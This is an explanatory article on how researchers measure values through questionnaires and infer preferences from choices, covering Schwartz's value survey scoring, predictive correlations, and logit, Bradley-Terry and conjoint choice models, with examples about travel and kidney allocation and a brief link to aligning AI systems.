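# Whether stated values predict behaviour, and how preferences are inferred from choices

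## What statements and choices can each show

Researchers find out what matters to people mainly by asking them or by watching what they choose. Psychologists and survey researchers have mostly worked from answers, and economists mostly from choices. Researchers try to predict what a person will do later from their answers, and to infer what the person prefers from their choices. Sometimes they also write a general rule that would explain the choices. Both inferences can fail, for largely different reasons.

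AI designers can tell a system in words what people value, or have it learn preferences from people's choices. When a trained system describes its own values, designers also need to know whether that description predicts what it will do.

### The basic terms

Anna visits her sister in another city several times a year, and she can go by train or by plane. In a survey, she answers that protecting nature is very important to her. This is a *value*, a broad goal or standard that a person treats as important across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds in *Basic Human Values* that people rank their values against one another, and that pursuing one can get in the way of another. For example, a person who chases personal success will often have less time for people who need help. Anna probably also values her savings and her free time, so we can infer little about how she will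 travel from her survey answer unless we know how she ranks nature against them.

Anna also thinks well of taking the train. This is an *attitude*, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one particular thing or action. It may come from her value or from the comfortable seats. Schwartz illustrates the link between values and attitudes with a European survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave high priority to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who gave high priority to hedonism or universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tended to agree more. Both the values and the attitude were measured by asking questions, so the comparison did not involve behaviour. Researchers do not always separate values from attitudes. The European Social Survey (2023),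 which collected those answers, notes that survey researchers usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, politics, work and so on. It therefore helps to check which questions a finding about "values" is based on.

In March, Anna says that she will take the train in May. This is an *intention*, a stated plan to perform a particular action. When she ranks a €90 train ticket above a €60 flight, that ranking is a *preference*. A preference is always a comparison, so Anna can have a good opinion of both trains and planes and still prefer one. A *principle* is a general rule in words that is meant to explain or guide many choices, such as "take the train unless it costs a lot more". Anna may follow this rule knowingly, or an observer may have written it after looking through her bookings. Oyserman (2015) points out in *Values, Psychological Perspectives* that a value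 can be tied to a choice without anyone saying so. If Anna doesn't mention nature when she books, that isn't evidence that nature played no part in her choice.

### Stated and revealed preferences

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through purchases. If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase counts as evidence that they prefer the one they bought. Economists call this a *revealed preference*, meaning one inferred from a choice that has real consequences for the chooser. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked, with nothing depending on the answer.

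Suppose a survey shows Anna the two tickets and asks which she would book, and she ticks the train. She does not have to buy the ticket or make the six-hour journey. She has reported what she thinks she would do, or perhaps what she would like the researcher to think she would do. A *hypothetical choice* like this is therefore a statement, however realistic the scenario. If the researcher had told Anna beforehand that she would have to buy one of the tickets she ticked, drawn by lot, the same tick would have revealed a preference.

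Statements have a large advantage over choices because they can cover options that don't exist yet. A researcher can ask Anna about a night train that no company runs, while her past bookings cover only the trains and flights that were on sale.

### From a statement to later behaviour

Several steps lie between saying "nature is very important to me" and taking the train in May. The best-known account of the later steps is the theory of planned behaviour. Newcastle University's *Theory of Planned Behaviour* says that intention drives behaviour and that three things shape intention: the person's attitude to the action, the "subjective norm" (roughly, what the person thinks others expect) and the person's sense of being able to do it. Control also matters after the intention is formed. The University of Pennsylvania's *Health Behavior and Health Education* explains that a favourable intention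 is expected to lead to the action only where the person has enough control over it.

Something can go wrong at each step. Anna may care about nature but doubt that one seat on a plane makes a difference. She may like trains but have an employer who wants her back on Sunday night. Or she may intend to take the train but find the line closed.

The inference also assumes that the question measured what the researcher had in mind, that Anna knows her own priorities and reports them honestly, and that they will be the same in May. Voting shows how these assumptions can fail. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, consider why people who tell an interviewer that they will not vote sometimes do. Some may say it to end the interview or to complain about politics, rather than to predict what they will do. Others may answer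 sincerely but fail to foresee that friends or a campaign will persuade them to vote, or may be bad at predicting their own behaviour.

### From choices to a principle

Now suppose an observer has never spoken to Anna and has only three of her bookings.

| Trip | Train | Flight | Anna booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €90 | €60 | Train |
| 2 | €110 | €60 | Train |
| 3 | €160 | €60 | Flight |

Anna paid €30 extra for the train, then €50 extra, and declined to pay €100 extra. If nothing else differed between the trips, we can infer from these choices that going by train is worth between €50 and €100 more to her than flying.

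Inferring a principle is less certain. "Take the train unless it costs over €75 more than the flight" fits all three bookings, but so does "take the train unless the ticket costs over €150". More trips like these might never show which rule Anna follows. A choice between a €140 train and a €30 flight would, because she would fly under the first rule and take the train under the second. A careful observer therefore sets some choices aside while forming the principle, then tests it on them. Neither rule shows Anna's motive. She may want to protect nature, be afraid of flying, or get a good day's work done on the train.

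The observer can make this inference without relying on Anna's honesty or self-knowledge, but needs to know a good deal about her situation. If the flight on the first trip had sold out, her booking is not evidence that she prefers the train. If she thought the train took four hours when it takes six, the booking reflects a mistake as well as a preference. The observer also has to assume that her preferences didn't change between trips, and that the recorded features, here only the prices, include the ones that influenced her choices.

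### How researchers report predictive strength

*Predictive validity* is how well a measure taken now predicts behaviour recorded later. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Say a researcher scores a thousand people on how much they value nature and counts their train trips over the following year. To get *r*, the researcher turns each score into standard deviations above or below the average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread), multiplies each person's two numbers together, and averages the products:

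r = (1/n) Σ zₓ z_y

When value scores and train trips are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best linear prediction of a person's trips is their value score multiplied by the correlation, *r*. With *r* = 0.3, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on valuing nature is predicted to be 0.3 standard deviations above average in train trips.

Many papers square this correlation. The result, r², is the share of the variance in trips (their average squared distance from the mean) that the forecasts account for. Here it is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%, which leaves 91% unexplained. The typical forecasting error is therefore √0.91, or about 95%, of what it would be if the researcher ignored the value scores and guessed the average for everybody.

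Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, object that squaring correlations makes effects look smaller than they are. In an example they borrow, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel correlates 0.447 with the total payoff and the dime 0.894, which is twice as much, as it should be, because a dime is worth twice as much as a nickel. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, as if the dime mattered four times as much. Their objection is right when comparing one influence with another, but the 91% still describes how much uncertainty about a person remains.

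A plainer translation comes from Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*. Split people into two equal groups, high and low on the value, and suppose that half of everybody shows the behaviour. The share is then 50% plus half of *r* in the high group and 50% minus half of *r* in the low group. For r = 0.3:

| | Took the train | Did not | Total |
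|---|---|---|---|
| Nature matters more | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Nature matters less | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, give the algebra behind this. For a two-by-two table whose row and column totals are all 100, the correlation is the product of the two cells on one diagonal minus the product of the two on the other, divided by 10,000. With cells of 65 and 35, that is (65 × 65 − 35 × 35) / 10,000 = 0.30. Squaring 0.30 gives 0.09, so 9% of the variance and 65 against 35 describe the same result.

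The translation assumes the even split, which Randolph and Edmondson themselves call artificial. If only 10% of people took the train, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that 19% of one group and 1% of the other took it, with the two groups still equal in size. The translation also exaggerates the difference when the correlation comes from graded scores, as questionnaire scores usually are, and the researcher then splits both measures at the middle. For that case, Funder and Ozer give an approximation of 50% plus or minus a third of *r*, which changes 65% against 35% to 60% against 40%.

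Whether a correlation of 0.3 is large depends on what it is compared with. Funder and Ozer cite a review of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology, which averaged 0.19. Only a quarter were above 0.29. Funder and Ozer also give examples from outside the field, including correlations of about 0.14 between taking painkillers such as ibuprofen and pain relief, and 0.44 between height and weight among American adults.

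### Predicting a group and predicting one person

A correlation that is respectable by these standards still leaves most individuals hard to predict. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, divides people into thirds on each of two measures and counts how often the thirds match. His example is conscientiousness and job performance, which correlate at about 0.25. Of the most conscientious third, 43.6% are also in the top third for performance, compared with 33.3% by chance, and 23.6% are in the bottom third. For people in the middle third, the conscientiousness score is almost useless for predicting performance. He calculates that "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" is true of more than half the people concerned only when the correlation exceeds 0.40. Gardner and Neufeld, in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, are more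 pessimistic. They find that prediction for the middle 80% of a population improves little as the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

Forecasts for a group can be much more accurate than forecasts for individuals, because individual errors may cancel. Rogers and Aida matched 11,025 people's answers in surveys before the 2008 American presidential election to public voting records. In the surveys, 9,272 people (84.1%) said they were almost certain to vote, and 84.1% of the whole sample did vote, so the answers forecast the sample's turnout almost exactly. Yet 13.3% of those who said they were almost certain to vote, about 1,230 people, had no recorded vote, and about as many people who had given other answers did vote. More than half of the 201 people who said they would not vote did so.

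The errors cancelled out partly by luck. When most errors run in one direction, the group forecast is wrong too. Before the 2009 election in New Jersey, Rogers and Aida had answers from 13,265 registered voters, chosen partly because they had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. About 66% said they would vote, and 41.5% did.

A correlation between what people say they will do and what they actually do measures how well the statements order people, not whether the statements are accurate on average. If everybody took exactly half as many train trips as they had announced, announced and actual trips would correlate perfectly, but a railway that planned its carriages by the announcements would run them half empty. Testing a claim that statements "predict behaviour" therefore requires checking both the ordering of people and the average.

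Predictions about a single person improve when they cover many acts instead of one. Funder and Ozer cite a baseball calculation in which a player's batting skill correlates only 0.056 with the result of one turn at bat. Over the roughly 550 turns of a season, the same skill separates stars from players who lose their place. They also cite work in which people's average behaviour over 14 days correlated between 0.80 and 0.90 with their average over the previous 14 days. Predicting behaviour from past behaviour is easier than predicting it from a questionnaire, but averaging helps in both cases. Anna's answer about nature may be a poor guide to her trip in May but a fair guide to her next fifty trips, as long as her reasons for flying vary.

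## Scoring questionnaire answers as a statement of values

Anna's answer that protecting nature is very important to her means little on its own, because people call most values important. Roccas and Sagiv (2017) report in *Values and Behavior* that power, the lowest-ranked value in most societies, still averages about 2.4 on a scale where 0 means "not important" and 3 means "important". To conclude that Anna puts benevolence above power, a researcher needs a list of the main things people care about, a few questions on each, and a way of turning the answers into priorities. Psychologists usually take all three from Schwartz.

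### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derives ten values from three problems that people everywhere have to solve: meeting their bodily needs, getting along with one another, and keeping their groups alive and well. He defines each value by its goal.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
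| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social expectations |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |

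The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so security is also next to power. One action can often serve two neighbouring values, such as power and achievement. Values that tend to conflict, such as stimulation and tradition, are on opposite sides. Schwartz sums up the circle in two oppositions. Self-direction and stimulation ("openness to change") are opposite security, conformity and tradition ("conservation"), and power and achievement ("self-enhancement") are opposite universalism and benevolence ("self-transcendence"). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

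The values shade into one another, so how many to distinguish is a matter of convenience. The newer version of the theory has 19 (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021). It splits universalism into three values (tolerance, concern for all people, and concern for nature), splits five other values into two each, and adds humility and "face" (protecting one's public image).

### The two questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 items, such as "pleasure (gratification of desires)", as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Respondents with little schooling found this too abstract, and Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire partly for them. It presents short descriptions of people, without using the word "values", and respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" One portrait for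 power begins "It is important to him to be rich". A portrait for conformity is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone".

Respondents compare the person in the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the person. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that the reverse comparison would draw attention to parts of people's self-image that have nothing to do with the value being measured.

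The portrait questionnaire comes in versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits. The European Social Survey has used the shortest, which takes most people two to five minutes.

### From answers to a profile

Suppose Anna fills in the 21-portrait version, which has three portraits for universalism and two for each of the other values. GESIS, a German social science institute, sets out the scoring in three steps.

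First, the researcher reverses the answer codes. They run from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all", and subtracting each from 7 makes higher numbers mean greater importance. Second, the researcher averages the answers for each value. Anna gets a 6 for the portrait of someone who wants to help the people around them and a 5 for the one about loyalty to friends, so her benevolence score is 5.5. Third, the researcher averages all 21 answers, which for Anna is 84 / 21 = 4.0, and subtracts that average from each value score. Psychologists call this step *centring*.

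| Value | Anna's answers, reversed | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.50 | +1.50 |
| Universalism | 5, 5, 6 | 5.33 | +1.33 |
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
| Hedonism | 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Security | 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Achievement | 4, 3 | 3.50 | −0.50 |
| Conformity | 3, 4 | 3.50 | −0.50 |
| Tradition | 4, 3 | 3.50 | −0.50 |
| Stimulation | 3, 3 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
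| Power | 2, 2 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The statement that Anna puts benevolence above power is based on a 3.5-point gap between her two scores. Centring subtracts the same number from all her scores, so it doesn't change the gap or the order of the scores. It makes a difference only when the researcher compares Anna with other people.

Anna's universalism score combines her 6 for nature with a 5 for equal treatment and a 5 for listening to people unlike herself, so it does not show how much she values nature in particular. People do not always give these the same priority. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the median of 49 cultural groups' average centred scores was +0.50 for concern for all people but −0.11 for nature. The 57-portrait version is better for measuring how much Anna values nature because it has three portraits on nature alone.

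### What centring removes

Take two more respondents, Ben and Carla, and a questionnaire with only three values.

| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Own mean | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |

Before centring, Ben seems to care as much about power as Carla does about benevolence. If Ben simply tends to give higher marks, that comparison is false and centring rightly removes it. But if Ben really cares more than Carla about all three values, centring removes a true difference between them. The six ratings fit both explanations equally well, so centred scores show a person's priorities but not how strongly the person holds any value.

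The usual argument for centring is that an action tends to serve some values at the expense of others, so behaviour depends on their relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reply that values may guide some people more than others, and that a person's mean rating may capture this difference. Among 54,673 respondents to the European Social Survey, the mean rating correlated 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centring reduced the correlation between the rated importance of self-direction and a sense of direction in life from 0.23 to 0.11.

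These results show that the mean rating carries some information, but not necessarily about values. Respondents rated their well-being in the same survey, so a habit of choosing favourable answers would raise both sets of ratings.

Centring also changes what a correlation means. In the same data, tradition correlated −0.10 with self-rated health before centring and −0.22 after. A high centred score for tradition means comparatively low scores for other values, so the second correlation also reflects those values.

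GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing priorities between people and for correlating a single value with another variable. It recommends uncentred scores when several values go into one regression. The ten centred scores, weighted by their number of questions, always add up to zero, so a regression that includes all ten cannot separate their effects.

### Ranking and best-worst choice

Researchers can also avoid the problem of generous and sparing raters by asking people to rank the values. The psychologist Milton Rokeach gave respondents two lists of 18 values to order from most to least important. Ben and Carla would produce the same ranking, so their answers would not need centring.

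Ranking also has drawbacks. Ordering 18 abstract words is hard, and people have to invent differences between values that matter equally to them. A ranking also omits the size of the gaps between values. Someone who would rate benevolence, security and power at 6, 5 and 1 gives the same ranking as someone who would rate them at 6, 2 and 1. Centred ratings distinguish these two people, with scores of +2, +1, −3 and +3, −1, −2. Ratings also allow ties, and in the Schwartz Value Survey they let people reject a value outright.

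Comparing values two at a time is easier than ranking a long list, but ten values make 45 pairs. Best-worst choice takes fewer questions because the respondent sees a few values at once and picks the most and the least important. If Anna sees benevolence, security, achievement and power, and picks benevolence as most important and power as least, those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except security against achievement. After several sets, each value can be scored as the number of times she picked it as most important minus the number of times she picked it as least important. This score also shows only relative importance.

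There is little evidence on which format works best. Roccas and Sagiv describe two comparisons of rating and ranking with Rokeach's list. In one, the two formats gave similar results. In the other, both yielded most of the expected correlations with attitudes, but ratings predicted attitudes better. This supports rating as the default for long lists, with best-worst choice as a good alternative when respondents rate every value as important. The Schwartz Value Survey partly mixes the two formats, since respondents first pick their most and least important values and then rate the others against them.

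### Habits of answering, and answers meant to look good

If some people give high marks more freely than others, even opposed values will correlate positively across respondents, because generous raters score high on both. Borg and Bardi found this pattern in all six of their samples, where 76% to 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive. In the extreme case, a respondent gives the same answer to every portrait, so all ten centred scores are zero and the researcher learns nothing about that person's priorities.

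People may also answer to look good. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that people tend to think it socially desirable to consider values important. The portrait questionnaires allow for this by offering four degrees of "like me" and only two of "not like me", so people can make finer distinctions where most answers fall.

Centring removes this kind of flattery only if the flattery raises all the answers equally. Suppose Dev cares equally about benevolence, security and power, and his honest ratings would be 4, 4, 4. To seem kind and modest, he answers 5, 4, 3. After centring, his scores are +1, 0, −1, the same as Ben's and Carla's.

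The scores alone cannot show that Dev gave flattering answers. A researcher could check whether people answer an interviewer differently than they answer anonymously, or add questions to detect flattering answers. But a person who gives flattering answers may also sincerely value fitting in, and correcting for the flattery would then remove part of that value from the scores. Borg and Bardi cite a long-term study by He and van de Vijver, who advised against such corrections because answering habits overlap with personality and values. Schwartz and colleagues subtitled their 1997 paper on the problem "Much substance, some style".

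Sincere answers can be flattering too. Roccas and Sagiv asked people how satisfied they were with their own values, and the average ratings were above 4.3 out of 5. People also rated their values as closer to their ideal self than their personality traits were. Anna's profile may therefore partly describe the person she would like to be.

### Reliability

With only two questions per value, one careless answer can move a score by a point or more. Researchers usually measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the questions about a value correlate more strongly and when there are more of them. For *k* questions with an average correlation of r̄:

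α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Two questions that correlate at 0.40 give an alpha of 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), which compares the four questionnaires, reports this average alpha for the 21-portrait version. The last column gives the share of samples in which researchers could tell all ten values apart on a map of the answers.

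| Questionnaire | Average alpha, ten values | Range across values | Samples separating all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey, 57 items | 0.61 | 0.54–0.71 | 30% |
| 21 portraits | 0.57 | 0.41–0.70 | 79% |
| 40 portraits | 0.64 | 0.47–0.75 | 44% |
| 57 portraits | 0.77 | 0.62–0.84 | 80% |

The 21-portrait version does well in the last column partly because its samples were large and came from fairly rich countries. On a stricter statistical test, it separates only seven values. GESIS estimates that among German respondents, power and achievement correlate at 0.98 once measurement error is removed, and tradition and conformity at 0.92, so a gap between Anna's scores within either pair means very little.

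Alpha gives a rough idea of which other gaps to trust. The typical error in a score is its standard deviation times √(1 − α). Value scores in the European Social Survey have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the error is √0.43, or about 0.66. If the errors in two scores are independent, the typical error in the gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 0.93. Gaps below about 1.8 points, roughly twice that error, could easily be noise. Anna's 3.5-point gap between benevolence and power is large enough to trust. Her 1.0-point gap between self-direction and security could easily be noise, and her 0.17-point gap between benevolence and universalism is negligible.

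Roccas and Sagiv would call this too strict. They argue that alpha is low because the values are broad, and that near-identical questions would raise it while measuring less. They show this with 1,892 Israeli students and different pairs of questions about tradition. One pair had an alpha of only 0.14 but correlated 0.63 with how religious the students said they were, while another had an alpha of 0.40 and correlated 0.04. So a score with a low alpha can still be useful. But one of the tradition questions is about being devout, which is close to asking about religiosity itself, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem.

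Repeating the questionnaire is a more direct test. Roccas and Sagiv cite correlations of 0.67 to 0.94 between first and second scores taken a month apart, and 0.50 to 0.66 for scores taken two years apart. Agreement between the two kinds of questionnaire is more modest, with benevolence scores from the portraits and from the Schwartz Value Survey correlating at 0.55.

### The same portrait in different countries

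People can understand a translated question differently even when every word is translated correctly. Schwartz had a second person translate each translated version back into English, then commented on the result. This process usually took about three rounds.

Researchers then check in three stages for remaining differences in the answers. They first check whether the same questions group together in every country. Next, they check whether a given difference in how strongly people hold a value shifts their answers by the same amount in each country. Finally, they check whether people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers wherever they live. Researchers can compare national averages only if this last condition holds.

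Schwartz and Cieciuch ran these checks on the 57-portrait version with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. For universalism, benevolence and humility together, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect fell from 0.953 to 0.947 at the second stage, within the permitted drop of 0.01. It fell to 0.877 at the third stage, which these values failed, as did all the others. Researchers can therefore compare how most values relate to other things in, for example, Ghana and Sweden, but shouldn't conclude from the averages that Ghanaians value security more than Swedes do.

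Power and achievement were a problem even before the third stage, and the statistical model separated them less well in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is harder, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

### Evidence for the circle

Researchers test the circle by drawing a map on which values lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled their 49 groups, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. They then compared each group's map with the pooled one. All 49 groups matched it closely on the first axis, and 40 did on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed. Because the pooled map includes every group's data, this comparison shows how far the groups agree with one another. The support for the theory comes from the order of the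 values on the pooled map.

Centring alone could produce some of the opposition between values. If one value rises above a person's mean, others must fall below it, and ten columns of random numbers would correlate at −0.11 on average after centring. But centring does not determine which values are opposite each other, and Borg and Bardi also found the circle in uncentred ratings.

The circle also predicts how values relate to other things. If something correlates most strongly with one value, the correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Borg and Bardi's correlations with self-rated religiosity follow this pattern. After centring, the strongest correlation is with tradition (0.30). In one direction, the correlations fall through benevolence (0.02), universalism (0.01), self-direction (−0.13) and stimulation (−0.14) to hedonism (−0.18). In the other, they fall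 through conformity (0.12), security (0.11), and power and achievement (both −0.04) to hedonism.

### What Anna's profile supports

A researcher can conclude that Anna saw herself, when she answered, as much more like people who care for those around them than like people who want wealth and authority. Because this is a self-report, it doesn't establish whether she acts that way.

The conclusion is also true of most people. Across the 29 countries in the GESIS data, the average rating was 4.84 for the portrait about helping others and 3.10 for the one about being rich, a gap of 1.74 points. Anna rated the same portraits 6 and 2, so her gap of 4 points is more than twice the average. We learn more about her from this comparison than from the order of her ratings alone. If she lives in Germany, where the average gap is 2.33, she stands out less.

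The researcher also can't treat the gap as a rate of exchange. Suppose Anna's employer offers her a promotion that would leave her less time for her sister. She might refuse it at one salary and accept it at another, and the researcher can't work out from a 3.5-point gap on a questionnaire what salary would change her mind. To find out, the researcher would have to give her choices in which the salary and the lost time vary.

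## Fitting weights to choices

To estimate what salary would persuade Anna to give up time with her sister, the researcher can ask her to pick one from each of thirty pairs of jobs that differ in salary and hours. The researcher can then fit a *choice model* to her answers. This formula calculates the probability of each choice from the features of the options and a set of *weights*, numbers that represent how much each feature counts.

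Researchers who study moral values often use a harder choice, in which the respondent says which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The choice is hypothetical, but the arithmetic is the same for choices with real consequences.

### Random utility and the logit formula

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair twice. Choice models allow for this by splitting the utility of each option into two parts, an approach called *random utility*:

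U = V + ε

V is a score that depends on the option's recorded features. ε (epsilon) is a random amount that covers everything else, such as a passing mood, a lapse of attention or a consideration that the researcher did not record. The person chooses the option with the higher total, U. The score is usually a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the amount of the first feature that the option has, w₁ is the weight on that feature, and so on.

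The chance of choosing option A over option B then depends on how the random part varies. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, make the usual assumption, which is that each option's random part is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This leads to the *logit* formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

P(A) is the probability of choosing A, V_A and V_B are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability rises towards 100% without reaching it. If the random part follows an ordinary bell curve instead, the formula is slightly different and is called probit. The two formulas usually lead to similar conclusions.

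### Two kidney patients

Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.10 for each year of life a patient would gain from the transplant and 0.20 for each year the patient has waited. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B but has waited 3 fewer years.

| Feature | A compared with B | Weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | +10 | 0.10 | +1.0 |
| Years waited | −3 | 0.20 | −0.6 |
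| Total | | | +0.4 |

The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60, so this respondent has a 60% chance of choosing A.

Dividing one weight by the other gives the rate at which the respondent trades years of waiting against years of life gained, which Anna's questionnaire scores could not provide. Since 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, the respondent counts one year of waiting as much as two years of life gained. B's three extra years of waiting therefore offset six of the ten extra years of life that A would gain, which leaves A ahead by four years of life gained, or 0.4 points.

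Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change that rate.

| Weights (gained, waited) | A's lead | Chance of choosing A | One year waited is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% | 2 years gained |
| 0.20, 0.40 | 0.8 | 69% | 2 years gained |
| 1.00, 2.00 | 4.0 | 98% | 2 years gained |

The overall size of the weights shows how consistently the respondent follows the trade-off. A person with weights of 0.20 and 0.40 makes the same trade-off as a person with weights of 0.10 and 0.20, but follows it more consistently. This does not mean the first person cares twice as much about patients. They may have firmer views, or may just have paid more attention. Comparing the ratios of people's weights is therefore safer than comparing the weights themselves.

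### Where the weights come from

To estimate the weights, the researcher runs the formula backwards. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals A's lead:

ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = V_A − V_B

Suppose the respondent sees 100 pairs of patients in which the only difference is that one patient would gain 10 more years, and chooses that patient 73 times. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1.0, and dividing by 10 gives a weight of 0.10 per year gained. In another 100 pairs, the only difference is that one patient has waited 5 years longer. If the respondent also chooses that patient 73 times, dividing 1.0 by 5 gives a weight of 0.20 per year waited.

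Most surveys vary all the features at once, so a computer has to search for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. If the respondent chose A in the example above, weights of 0.10 and 0.20 gave that choice a probability of 0.60. Weights of 0.10 and 0.40 would have put B ahead by 0.2 and lowered the probability of choosing A to 0.45. One choice is weak evidence, but these differences add up over hundreds of choices. The method fails when a respondent always follows a simple rule. If someone always chooses the patient who has waited longer, a larger weight on waiting always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit.

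*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) fitted weights for each participant separately. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in years gained, years waited, elderly dependents, working hours after the transplant and obesity. On the repeated controversial pairs, participants changed their answers more often when the two patients' fitted scores were close, as random utility implies.

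A weighted sum also assumes that each extra year of waiting counts the same. In that study, patients had waited between one and seven years, so weights fitted to the answers would be poor evidence about a patient who had waited for twenty. Even within that range, some people don't reason this way. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney choices. Ten of them used cut-offs or other rules that a constant weight doesn't capture, such as considering whether a patient has any dependents but not how many.

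Predictions can be accurate even when the weights misdescribe a person's reasoning. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) compared a standard logit model with a more flexible one that allows cut-offs, testing both on choices not used for fitting. The standard model predicted 90% of choices correctly in one study and 89% in the other, and the flexible model 90% in both. For one participant, the flexible model showed that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. The standard model did not capture this difference, yet its accuracy was only two percentage points lower (76% against 78%).

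### Bradley-Terry scores

Sometimes a researcher wants a score for each whole option rather than a weight for each feature. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives each option a positive number *p* for its strength. The probability of choosing option *i* over option *j* is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logit formula in another form, with p = e^V. If patient B has a strength of 1, patient A's lead of 0.4 gives A a strength of e^0.4, or 1.49. The probability of choosing A is then 1.49 / 2.49, which is again 60%.

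*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with three imaginary patients. Out of 100 people, 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. With the strength of *a* set at 1.00, the best estimates are 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. These strengths imply 64%, 71% and 59% for the same three choices. The match isn't exact because only two strengths can be adjusted to fit three percentages. Larger differences would suggest that no single set of strengths describes the choices. For example, no set of strengths could fit the choices if most people chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

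In Freedman and colleagues' survey, 289 people each compared all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. The strongest profile, a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems, scored 1.00. The same profile with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Almost everyone might choose a patient who would gain eleven years of life over one who would gain ten, because there is no reason to do otherwise. The researchers used the scores only to break ties between kidney matchings that helped equally many patients. When they replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, their simulated matchings hardly changed.

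### Conjoint experiments

In a *conjoint experiment*, a computer builds the options by drawing their features at random, and respondents choose between them. Researchers usually report the *average marginal component effect* of a feature. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Random assignment makes this effect easy to estimate. If respondents choose 58% of the options that have a feature and 42% of those that don't, the estimate is 16 percentage points.

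This calculation doesn't require a weighted sum or a logit curve. But *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that the effects are not rates of exchange. A 16-point effect for one feature and an 8-point effect for another do not show that people would trade one unit of the first for two of the second. In a logit model, the same one-point gain in score raises a 50% probability to 73% but a 95% probability only to 98%, so the average effect also depends on what else is in the options.

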